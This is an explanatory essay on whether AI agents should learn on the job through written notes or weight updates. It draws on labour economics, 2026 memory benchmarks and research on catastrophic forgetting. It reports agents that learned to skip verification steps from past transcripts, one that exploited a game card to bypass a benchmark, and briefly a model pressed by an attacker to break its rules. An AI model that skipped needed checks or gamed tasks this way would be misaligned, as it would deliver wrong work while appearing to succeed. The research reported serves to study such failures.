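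### What workers lose when a job ends

When workers lose a job, they lose the value of anything that was useful only there. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992). In the long run, these workers' annual earnings were about 25% lower than they otherwise would have been. Their earnings had begun to fall before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms had large losses. The researchers attributed most of the loss to "some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship".

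Some of that 25% may have nothing to do with learning. Jacobson, Lalonde and Sullivan (1993) acknowledged in the published version that they couldn't distinguish layoffs from resignations or dismissals for poor work. About 20% of the workers who left never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, and some of them may have moved away or retired.

*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) used records from Washington state to study workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. The loss of a good match between worker and employer explained more than half of the fall in hourly wages. Differences in how well employers paid their workers in general explained only 17% of the earnings losses, and 70% of the displaced workers moved to employers that were at least as generous as their old ones. A good match can come from years of learning, or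 from a worker happening to suit the job from the first day.

Poletaev and Robinson's *Human capital specificity* offers some support for Lazear. They described jobs by the mix of four basic skills each required, and found that displaced workers' wage losses depended more on a change in that mix than on a change of industry or occupation in itself. A model with all four skills would avoid this kind of loss too.

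### How quickly output rises

A few economists have measured output directly. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) used monthly records to follow 1,225 new installers at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, for up to 19 months. After a year, an installer fitted 53% more windscreens than when he started. Installers on hourly pay improved by 62%, yet their pay didn't rise. Shaw and Lazear compared each worker with himself, so the departure of weak installers doesn't explain the gain, though greater effort may explain some of it. They couldn't tell how much of the skill would have been useful at another windscreen company.

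Workers in simple jobs may stop learning quite soon. Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved rapidly for a few months, with no noticeable gains after six months. He concluded that their learning couldn't explain the savings that factories make as their total output grows. Those savings presumably came from better equipment, methods and organisation. A factory can therefore keep improving after its workers have stopped, which is an encouraging precedent for frozen models.

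The most useful evidence for comparing people with AI comes from a survey of managers at 2,747 Danish firms, reported in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The managers estimated how long a new employee in their firm's most common occupation would need to reach the point where more time at the firm brought no substantial gain. For someone with no relevant experience, about half said one year and a tenth said five or more. The average was 2.2 years overall and 1.8 years for office and customer service jobs. For someone with at least ten years of relevant experience, the overall average was 0.7 years.

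A capable frozen model is more like that experienced newcomer than like a beginner. Caplin and colleagues also estimated how fast productivity grows on the job, which gives a rough value for what the newcomer still lacks. If productivity grows at a rate *R* for the *T* years it takes to reach its maximum, then a new employee's starting productivity, as a share of that maximum, is

$$e^{-RT}.$$

For the jobs that are quickest to learn, *R* is 12% a year and *T* is half a year for an experienced newcomer, who therefore starts at 94% of full productivity. For the slowest, *R* is 7.6% and *T* is 1.1 years, so an experienced newcomer starts at 92%. Beginners start at 89% and 64% respectively, so in the slowest jobs an experienced newcomer has already done most of the learning elsewhere. In a job that produces £30,000 of work a year, a 6 to 8% shortfall is worth £1,800 to £2,400 a year. A person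 makes up this shortfall within months, but an agent that kept nothing between sessions would lose that amount every year.

This estimate may well be too low. Caplin and colleagues inferred starting productivity from starting pay, assuming that pay and productivity balance out over the time an employee is likely to stay. They also used the smallest gap between pay and productivity that was consistent with the managers' answers. Even so, they found that productivity rose with tenure two to three times as fast as wages. The gap was far bigger for Safelite's hourly installers. An average can also understate how much rare mistakes matter. For example, an agent that handles 93% of invoices correctly may still need a clerk to check all of them.

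### Facts, tacit skill and trust

None of these studies separates knowledge that a newcomer could have read in a file from knowledge that takes practice. Approval limits, contract terms, the names of people to call and the steel supplier's freight can all be written in a file, and an agent can use them without any change to its weights.

The clerk's feel for a suspicious mismatch is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. Apprentices acquire it by watching, trying and being corrected. Changing a model's weights has the best chance of beating notes and worked examples on the part of a job that depends on tacit knowledge. Economists can't say how large that part is, because they measure its effect on pay or output together with everything else.

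Relationships and trust differ because much of the learning happens in other people. The oven maker may let a clerk approve payments of £10,000 alone after she has worked for two years without a serious mistake. A supplier's accountant may tell her about a billing problem because they have dealt with each other for years. Becker counted an employer's spending on discovering its workers' abilities as a specific investment, because it loses its value when they leave. An agent with fixed weights can earn this kind of trust if it has a stable identity and a record of its work. Changing the weights could reduce that trust, because two years of good decisions by one version are weaker evidence about the next.

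The 25% of earnings that Pennsylvania's displaced workers lost includes the value of trust, good matches between workers and employers, and facts that a file could hold, so it isn't an estimate of what an AI would gain from learning in its weights.

### Training a worker that can be copied

In Becker's theory, firms share the gains from specific training, which teaches skills useful only at that firm, because workers can quit. An AI agent can't leave for a competitor on its own initiative, so the firm doesn't have to pay it to stay. The firm can also save a copy of the trained agent, shut the agent down when there is no work and restore it later, whereas a clerk who was laid off may have found another job. The firm can still lose the agent, as it would a worker who quits, if the vendor retires the base model or withdraws the service.

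Copying also raises the return on training. In the example above, £4,000 of training produces a gain with a present value of £4,000, so it breaks even. If ten copies of an agent used the same lessons, the gain would be £40,000. The oven maker has only enough invoices for one agent, so it would benefit much less than a bank with thousands of similar jobs. Firm-specific learning is therefore more attractive to large customers, even before counting the cost of serving private weights.

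A vendor can sell a model's general skills to every customer, so, like Becker's trainee, it should bear the cost of acquiring them. It could do so through the discounts that Patel expects for customers who let a model train on their work. But a shared model can work for a customer and its competitor on the same day, whereas a human trainee would have to leave the first firm before helping the second. A customer might therefore reasonably want the discount to cover the advantage it gives up as well as the time its staff spend on corrections.

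### Who owns what an agent learns

Becker could assume that workers own their skills, because "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it". An agent's skills can be used without its permission, so ownership depends on contracts and on who controls the stored learning. The oven maker controls its notes, and the vendor controls its shared weights. The firm may have a contractual right to an adapter that the vendor hosts, but it can't use the adapter if the vendor refuses to run it.

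Economists call the resulting bargaining problem hold-up. Suppose the oven maker's clerks spend £4,000 worth of time in the first year correcting an agent, and the vendor stores the lessons in an adapter that the firm can't take elsewhere. In the second year, the trained agent is worth £6,000 more to the firm than an untrained one from a rival. The vendor will retire the base model after that year, so it is too late for the firm to start again with someone else. When the contract comes up for renewal, the clerks' time is already spent, so the two sides bargain over the whole £6,000. If the vendor raises its price enough to take half, the firm keeps £3,000 after spending £4,000. A firm that expects this won't train the agent, even though training would have produced a net gain of £2,000.

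Sharing the cost in advance would help, as it does for the clerk. If the vendor took £2,000 off the first year's price, each side would pay £2,000 and later receive £3,000. They could also agree the second year's price at the start, although it is hard to write a contract about lessons nobody has learned yet. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) argues that investment in general skills can reduce hold-up between employers and workers. For AI customers, the simplest protection is to keep the lessons in notes and records of past corrections, which any vendor's model can use. Hold-up is therefore a reason to choose written memory even when an adapter would work slightly better.

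The clerk can also lose bargaining power by teaching the agent. The oven maker pays her more than she could earn elsewhere because her knowledge of the suppliers is worth more to it than to any other firm. Once she has explained that knowledge in notes and corrections, the firm can use it without her. She may therefore correct the agent's obvious mistakes and keep the rest of what she knows to herself, unless the firm pays her to teach the agent or guarantees her job.

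## Experiments on memory in text against changes to the weights

Researchers can compare how an AI agent does on the same task with everything it has learned and with its memory wiped, a test economists can't run on a clerk. Several groups did this in 2026. Most kept the model's weights fixed and compared ways of storing experience as text. A few also trained the weights on the same experience, and that comparison bears most directly on Patel's argument.

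### Subtracting what the agent could already do

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, put agents through sequences of related tasks in six fields: programming, database queries, radio monitoring, medical cohort studies, sales forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through it, such as the weaknesses of one poker opponent. A strong model might score well without learning anything, so they measured gain, which is the reward *r* on task *t* with the agent's history minus the reward without it:

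$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

To average across fields, they divided the mean gain by the room the agent had to improve:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. Suppose it needs 12 queries without its history and 6 with it. Its reward then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is 50% of the possible gain of 0.8. Halfway through the sequence, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is no longer true.

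The simplest kind of memory is to keep the whole transcript in the context window. Asawa and colleagues compared it with a notepad that the model edits itself, with Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and with ACE, which maintains a playbook. They also tried Claude Code, which summarises its conversation as it grows. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives slightly different figures from the paper:

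| Memory and model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Whole transcript, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

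Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the transcript beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the transcript in the paper and better on the leaderboard. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is also twice as large on the leaderboard as in the paper, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The sequences contain only 12 to 120 tasks, which gave transcripts an advantage they would lose in a long job.

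A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its whole transcript, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The leading system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in programming, poker or the cohort studies. Medical experts had confirmed that the cohort studies contained something to learn, but correlations in them seem to have misled every system.

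Agents also held on to early mistakes in the database sequence, often keeping a wrong belief about the tables even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. When conditions changed from one phase to the next, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying over old lessons, but it picked up new ones slowly. Agents with whole transcripts adapted quickly within a phase, and GPT-5.4 kept almost nothing useful from one phase to the next.

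It is hard to say whether a 25% gain is poor, because Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, is still working on human scores for some tasks. The leaderboard lists only the original 12 systems, none newer than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April. None of these systems trains its weights, so the benchmark only compares different kinds of text memory.

### Newer models learn more from practice

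A test with newer models is more favourable to notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has an agent play the opening of an obscure board game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the score is the number of objectives, out of 21, completed in the better of the last two. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent's software regularly condenses its context, so specific details may be lost unless the agent writes them down.

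Epoch AI measures how much the practice helps by also giving each model only two playthroughs, both scored, and comparing the results. In July, practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. This fits the prediction in *When Memories Get Good* that models would use written memory much better in 2026 and 2027, though the evidence comes from a single game.

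Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, criticised the agents for leaving contradictions uncorrected in their notes and letting irrelevant anecdotes pile up. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. An agent given better tools for keeping notes might therefore have learned more.

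Scores can also rise because an agent finds a trick. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when the model discovered how to use one card to bypass much of the game, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI then banned the card. An employer might welcome such a shortcut, but finding one is weak evidence of how well an agent learns everything else.

The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work but can't isolate learning. Each of its 120 jobs has five assignments, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. In one job, a chip engineer assesses an upgrade, tracks down a bug, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice for customers. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing all five assignments in 23.3% of the jobs. Of the assignments it reached at each stage, it passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, in order.

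These pass rates don't improve steadily, but the agent may still have learned something. Later stages have longer checklists, which lowers the pass rate, but only the jobs that suit the agent get that far, which raises it. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what the agents retained would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each job. It does show that the surrounding software matters. With the same six models, the agent programs Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw completed an average of 28.2% and 16.8% of assignments, respectively.

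### Transcripts, training and both together

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of memory in text with changes to the weights. The researchers, from UC San Diego and Apple, tested 14 ways of learning on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, using 109 tasks in four environments. They ran each method with five different task orders. They scored the agent's attempts at each task before it had learned anything from that task, so a higher score had to come from experience with earlier tasks.

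The experiments used transcripts of earlier attempts as text memory, and updated weights by training an adapter with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent makes 16 attempts at a task, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward. If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail equally, every score is zero and the adapter learns nothing. SDPO is a version of the self-distillation that Patel favours, in which the teacher copy receives a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one.

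The table gives success rates in per cent. The transcript rows are for the policy with the highest average, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when space ran out.

| What the agent learned from | Fixing a Python library (22 tasks) | Managing files (21) | Simulated laboratory (22) | Fixing database queries (44) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
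| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Transcripts alone raised average success by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning alone. Self-distillation lowered average success slightly, mostly because it hurt performance so much on the file tasks. That is a poor result for the method Patel prefers, although it comes from testing one recipe on one small model.

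Adding reinforcement learning to the best transcript policy gained only 2.2 points, and the averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. With three of the four transcript policies, the combination won 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 20 tosses about one time in eight. The evidence is stronger for the fourth policy, which also kept failed attempts and stopped adding transcripts when the space ran out. Adding reinforcement learning to that policy gained 6.3 points, and the combination won all 20 comparisons. Reinforcement learning may be most useful when the memory contains many bad examples.

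Every method in the experiment had an advantage because the agent made 16 attempts at each task and an automatic grader marked them all. The invoice agent gets one attempt at booking each invoice, so it couldn't compare a good attempt with a bad one unless the firm built a simulator or replayed old invoices.

### Experience that teaches an agent to skip checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents with transcripts spent much less time exploring. They read less of the program's code, and on the file tasks they almost stopped looking up how the software worked, because the transcripts of earlier attempts already contained the answers. A new employee picks up this kind of local knowledge in the first few weeks.

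But the agents also learned to skip steps they still needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query to test it. By the last task in one sequence, they did this in all 16 attempts, whereas the agent without memory always ran a query first. The agents had seen many short, successful attempts, and they seem to have copied the length of those attempts as well as the facts in them.

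In one of the file tasks, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with transcripts asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted its work. An agent also trained with reinforcement learning worked out the right share, $29.75, and read back all three requests before it finished. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with transcripts alone.

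Adding reinforcement learning brought back checks like these in all four environments while keeping most of the time savings. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to a correct result, so it can discourage a shortcut learned from the transcripts. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the extra checks caused the higher scores. They suggest testing this by forcing agents to make the checks or preventing them from doing so.

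A firm could try to restore a dropped check without training anything. If the invoice agent stopped opening delivery notes after a few hundred routine bookings, the oven maker could set its software to block each booking until the agent had opened the note. This works for checks that someone has thought of. Reinforcement learning might also restore others, but only if the firm can tell the agent which results were wrong.

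### Which changes need new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another small model, to test whether different kinds of change require different kinds of learning. Two methods store lessons as text, four retrain all the weights, and two keep compressed information or make small temporary updates.

Self-distillation did best when the model had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology. One version of it was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, a text method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best-scoring version, raised the finance score quickly but lost almost all of that gain after moving on to biology.

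Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The model had to learn 500 changed facts at a time from monthly copies of Wikipedia without losing the unchanged ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the self-distilled model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning was the only method of retraining the whole model that learned new facts without a matching loss of old ones.

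The third test was to predict whether a share would rise or fall in the month after the company's annual report. Reinforcement learning and both text methods got worse at predicting later years, while self-distillation got better, reaching about 62% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the data end in 2020, so later training years left fewer future years to predict.

The paper concludes from these results that text methods alone are insufficient in most of the situations it tested. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because GEPA has to fit everything into one set of instructions, and the test that guided its rewriting included only changed facts. A folder of notes doesn't have to be rewritten as a whole, so the oven maker's agent can learn about a new cleaning contractor without changing what it knows about steel.

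Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, tested this difference on an agent that repairs programs. After learning from one type of bug, the agent wrote itself a 360-character instruction. When it read that instruction before every task, its average score was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 it got with no new instructions. When it read the instruction only before tasks of the same type, its average score was 0.816. The instruction was the same in both cases, so the loss came entirely from reading it before other types of task.

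In 27 longer sequences, Cheng and colleagues found that agents with separate memories scored 0.055 higher than agents with no learning, and accepted no instruction that the hidden tests showed to be harmful. However, the test labelled each task with its type. The supplier's name on an invoice serves as a similar label, so an agent can easily find the note about freight. A new kind of fraud has no label, so the agent would have to recognise which lesson applied.

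Fallah and colleagues' test is the clearest case in which changing the weights worked better than adding text. Examples in the context did not help their model keep to its rules when an attacker pressed it, while training nearly tripled its success rate. The model already had the rules, so it needed to follow them more reliably rather than get more information. In the UC San Diego and Apple experiment too, text seems to have supplied most of the facts, while reinforcement learning improved the agent's habits. If that pattern holds, most of what the invoice agent has to learn about suppliers belongs in notes, and training would help more with teaching it when to be suspicious.

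### Corrections that another model can use

Both kinds of learning depend on feedback, which a business may already produce through its work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a frozen model could learn from such feedback. They work for The Memory Company and used its memory product, Spark. Their agent handled 97 requests from simulated bank customers, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents.

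Without memory, the agent running on Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. When it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate rose to 10.3%. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 17.0%. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. So the oven maker would do better to have its clerks explain what the agent should have done than just reject its work.

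However, the agents improved only when the same requests came back. In the first round, they did about as well with memory as without it, even though by the end of it the memory contained lessons from most of the other requests. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the requests had little in common. Their result applies most directly to recurring problems, such as the steel supplier's freight, and is weaker evidence of whether an agent can turn one lesson into a general skill.

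The same experiment tested whether one model could use another's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% while building its own. Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes, although Mistral was the much weaker model. This is some evidence that notes would protect a firm against hold-up, because they stayed useful to another company's model.

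Such transfers don't always work. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's memory made another perform worse than it did with no memory, because the memory contained the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. Their own notes followed a strict format, with one rule for each situation and important values copied exactly, which probably helped the transfer.

### Short sequences and immediate marking

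None of these agents did a job for months. The longest sequence in the UC San Diego and Apple experiment has 44 tasks, fewer than the invoice agent handles in a day. Weight updates might do better over a longer period, since they can keep accumulating after the transcripts have filled the available space. The 44 database tasks provide slight evidence of this, as reinforcement learning alone scored 33.1% and the best transcript policy scored 32.7%. But that difference is well within the margin of error, and transcripts also made agents more likely to skip queries on these tasks.

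Longer practice doesn't necessarily help an agent that keeps notes. Epoch AI tried giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but stopped because the extra eight had little effect. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. If notes stop helping after ten attempts while a person keeps improving, Patel's saxophone comparison would have more support than short tests give it.

Model size is another problem. All the experiments here that trained weights on an agent's own work used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, while the tests on leading models didn't change the weights. Leading models have become much better at learning from notes since July, so results from small models may understate how well text memory now works. Larger models might also learn more from the same amount of training. Comparing text memory with weight training on a leading model would require access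 to its weights, which few outside researchers have.

Finally, most of these agents found out promptly how well they had done. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, a perfectly reliable grader marked every attempt as soon as it ended. But the oven maker discovered only in December that its agent had paid £3,200 in freight charges twice in September. Until then, an agent that learned from apparent successes would have kept treating that payment as a good example.

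## Whether a network can keep learning without forgetting

A model can accumulate learning in its weights over a long job only if each new lesson leaves the earlier ones intact, and in ordinary training it often doesn't. A network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so training it on facts about the cleaning contractor can damage its knowledge of steel. Researchers have reduced this forgetting considerably since 2025, mostly in small models. The largest model discussed here has 397 billion weights, but its test covered only one round of training by a team of engineers, not months of an agent learning by itself.

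### How one lesson overwrites another

Training works by measuring how wrong a network's answers are, a quantity called the loss, and calculating how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, and a training step moves every weight a little way against it. Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes a step of size η for task B. The loss on the old task changes by approximately

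$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B.$$

*g* is the gradient for each task, and *H*<sub>A</sub> describes how sharply the loss on A curves. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the first term is positive and the step makes the network worse at A. If the network has already learned A perfectly, *g*<sub>A</sub> is zero and only the second term matters. The loss on A then rises whenever the step for B changes a combination of weights that A depends on.

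A network with two weights can show this. Suppose it scores how suspicious an invoice is by computing *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the price doesn't match the order and *x*₂ is 1 if the invoice comes from the steel supplier. A mismatched steel invoice should score 0, because the difference is only freight, and it does when both weights are zero. The network then trains on mismatched invoices from other suppliers, which should score 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, one step raises *w*₁ to 0.5. That improves the score for the other suppliers but also raises the steel score to 0.5 and the steel loss from 0 to 0.125, as the formula predicts. Further training raises *w*₁ to 1, and the network then scores every mismatched steel invoice as suspicious.

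Setting *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to −1 would get both kinds of invoice right. Training on the other suppliers can't produce these weights, because *x*₂ is always zero for them and so *w*₂ never changes. If the training alternates between the two kinds of invoice, the weights reach 0.94 and −0.94 after ten steps on each. The network had enough capacity for both kinds, but it forgot the old one because the new data contained no examples of it.

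Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums that added one, then 17 that added two. After a single round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. In a second experiment, they trained a network on one list of paired items, then another. At the point where people in an earlier study still remembered half of the first list, the network remembered almost none of it. Changing the learning rate, adding units and freezing some of the weights didn't help enough.

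Making a network harder to change protects old knowledge but makes new learning harder. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes this as a constraint on both brains and artificial networks. Stephen Grossberg, the neuroscientist who named the dilemma, has since 1976 proposed a different kind of network, which learns when an input matches its expectations instead of when its answer is wrong. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), he compares fixes for ordinary networks to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system. He lists successful uses of his own design, such as remote sensing, but developers of large language models still use the error-based learning he rejects.

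### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network trained for long enough can also become bad at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues separated this problem from forgetting by scoring networks only on material that was still in their training data. In one test, networks trained on 1,200 pictures per task to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks were drawn from half a million possible pairs and didn't get harder. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th, most did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

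In another test, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of picture, five at a time, while still training on the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind a network retrained from scratch, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated walking robot did much worse. It improved for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

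Inside these networks, many of the neuron-like units had gone dormant or come to duplicate one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where *h* is the unit's output and the *w*ₖ are the weights that pass it on. From time to time the method resets the least useful unit. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units also have a grace period before the method can reset them again. In the test with 100 kinds of picture, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates, and this removed the loss of plasticity altogether. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well in the test with pairs of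 objects.

Dohare and colleagues didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They also note that the problem may not appear when there are few tasks. A firm that trains a fresh adapter for every new base model might therefore never run into it. A shared model that kept learning while in use for years would be at much greater risk.

### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

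The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. It was enough for the two-weight network. But Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. A model retrained every month on everything since January would process 78 months' worth of data in a year instead of 12. Replaying only a sample takes less computation but may miss something important, and a firm that adapts a downloaded model usually doesn't have the original training data to sample from.

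Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which slows down changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. While the network learns task B, training minimises

$$L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(F_1 d_1^2 + F_2 d_2^2 + \dots + F_n d_n^2\right).$$

Here *L*<sub>B</sub> is the loss on task B, and *d*ᵢ is how far weight *i* has moved since the network learned task A. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring. The pull is stronger for weights with a higher *F*ᵢ, an estimate of how much task A depends on the weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. With this method, one network learned a long sequence of scrambled handwriting tasks with only a modest rise in errors, while earlier methods had managed two. On ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10, ordinary training never got above 1 because the network forgot each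 game as it learned the next. With the penalty, the agent learned to play several.

The penalty fails in the two-weight network. Both weights matter equally to the steel score, so with λ and both *F*ᵢ set to 1, *w*₁ stops at 0.5 and *w*₂ stays at zero. Every mismatched invoice then scores 0.5, which is wrong for steel and for everyone else. The formula treats each weight separately, so it penalizes raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, even though that would leave the steel score unchanged. This is less of a problem in large networks, which have so many weights that a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one.

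Estimating importance also takes a lot of computation. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that the exact calculation grows with the number of a network's outputs, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. Grossberg objects that the method needs an outside observer to do calculations offline. This fairly describes how the method estimates importance, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent worked out for itself which game it was playing, and telling it the game improved its performance only modestly.

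### Changing fewer weights

Detaching an adapter restores the original model, but the model can still lose old abilities while the adapter is attached. Jessy Lin, who later co-founded Engram, measured this with colleagues at Meta in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025). They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with a LoRA adapter, and by 11% with their own method, which learned the new facts at least as well.

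They had replaced one layer of the model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. Training changes just 500 slots at a time. To choose them, it scores each slot *i* by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{1{,}001}{b(i)+1},$$

where *c*(*i*) is how often the new material uses the slot and *b*(*i*) is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use it. A slot that accounts for 40 of 10,000 uses and appears in one ordinary batch scores about 0.025. A slot with 400 uses that appears in every ordinary batch scores zero, so training leaves it alone. This selection is essential. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new facts used, the model forgot badly again.

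The method originally required a model built with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models, and again reports minimal forgetting on tasks where full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's reasoning.

Some of the forgetting has a narrower cause. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models and found that the damage was concentrated in the weights used to score tokens that rarely occur in the new text. A one-line change to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Adding replay raised the reduction to 79.8% when a Qwen model learned Korean. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so developers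 have to apply the fix during training. The change is small enough to use everywhere, but it leaves a substantial share of the forgetting in place when used alone.

Google researchers have tried letting different parts of a network learn at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces a design called Hope, in which fast layers take in new information and slow ones change little. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers. A standard model lost most of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang, while one whose memory updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

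### Training on the model's own answers

Models also forget less when they learn from their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they learn to copy someone else's. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) addressed this difference, and later research attributes it to how much training changes the model. A human expert's answer may contain phrasing the model would rarely produce, so learning to copy it changes many behaviours unrelated to the task. When the model learns from its own attempts, training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely.

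Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which many jobs don't provide. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a demonstration. It uses the self-distillation that Patel favours, with an expert's answer in the teacher copy's context. On a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights got 42% right unaided and 100% with demonstrations, which made it good enough to teach. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the demonstrations.

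Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, in that order. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill as soon as it started learning the next.

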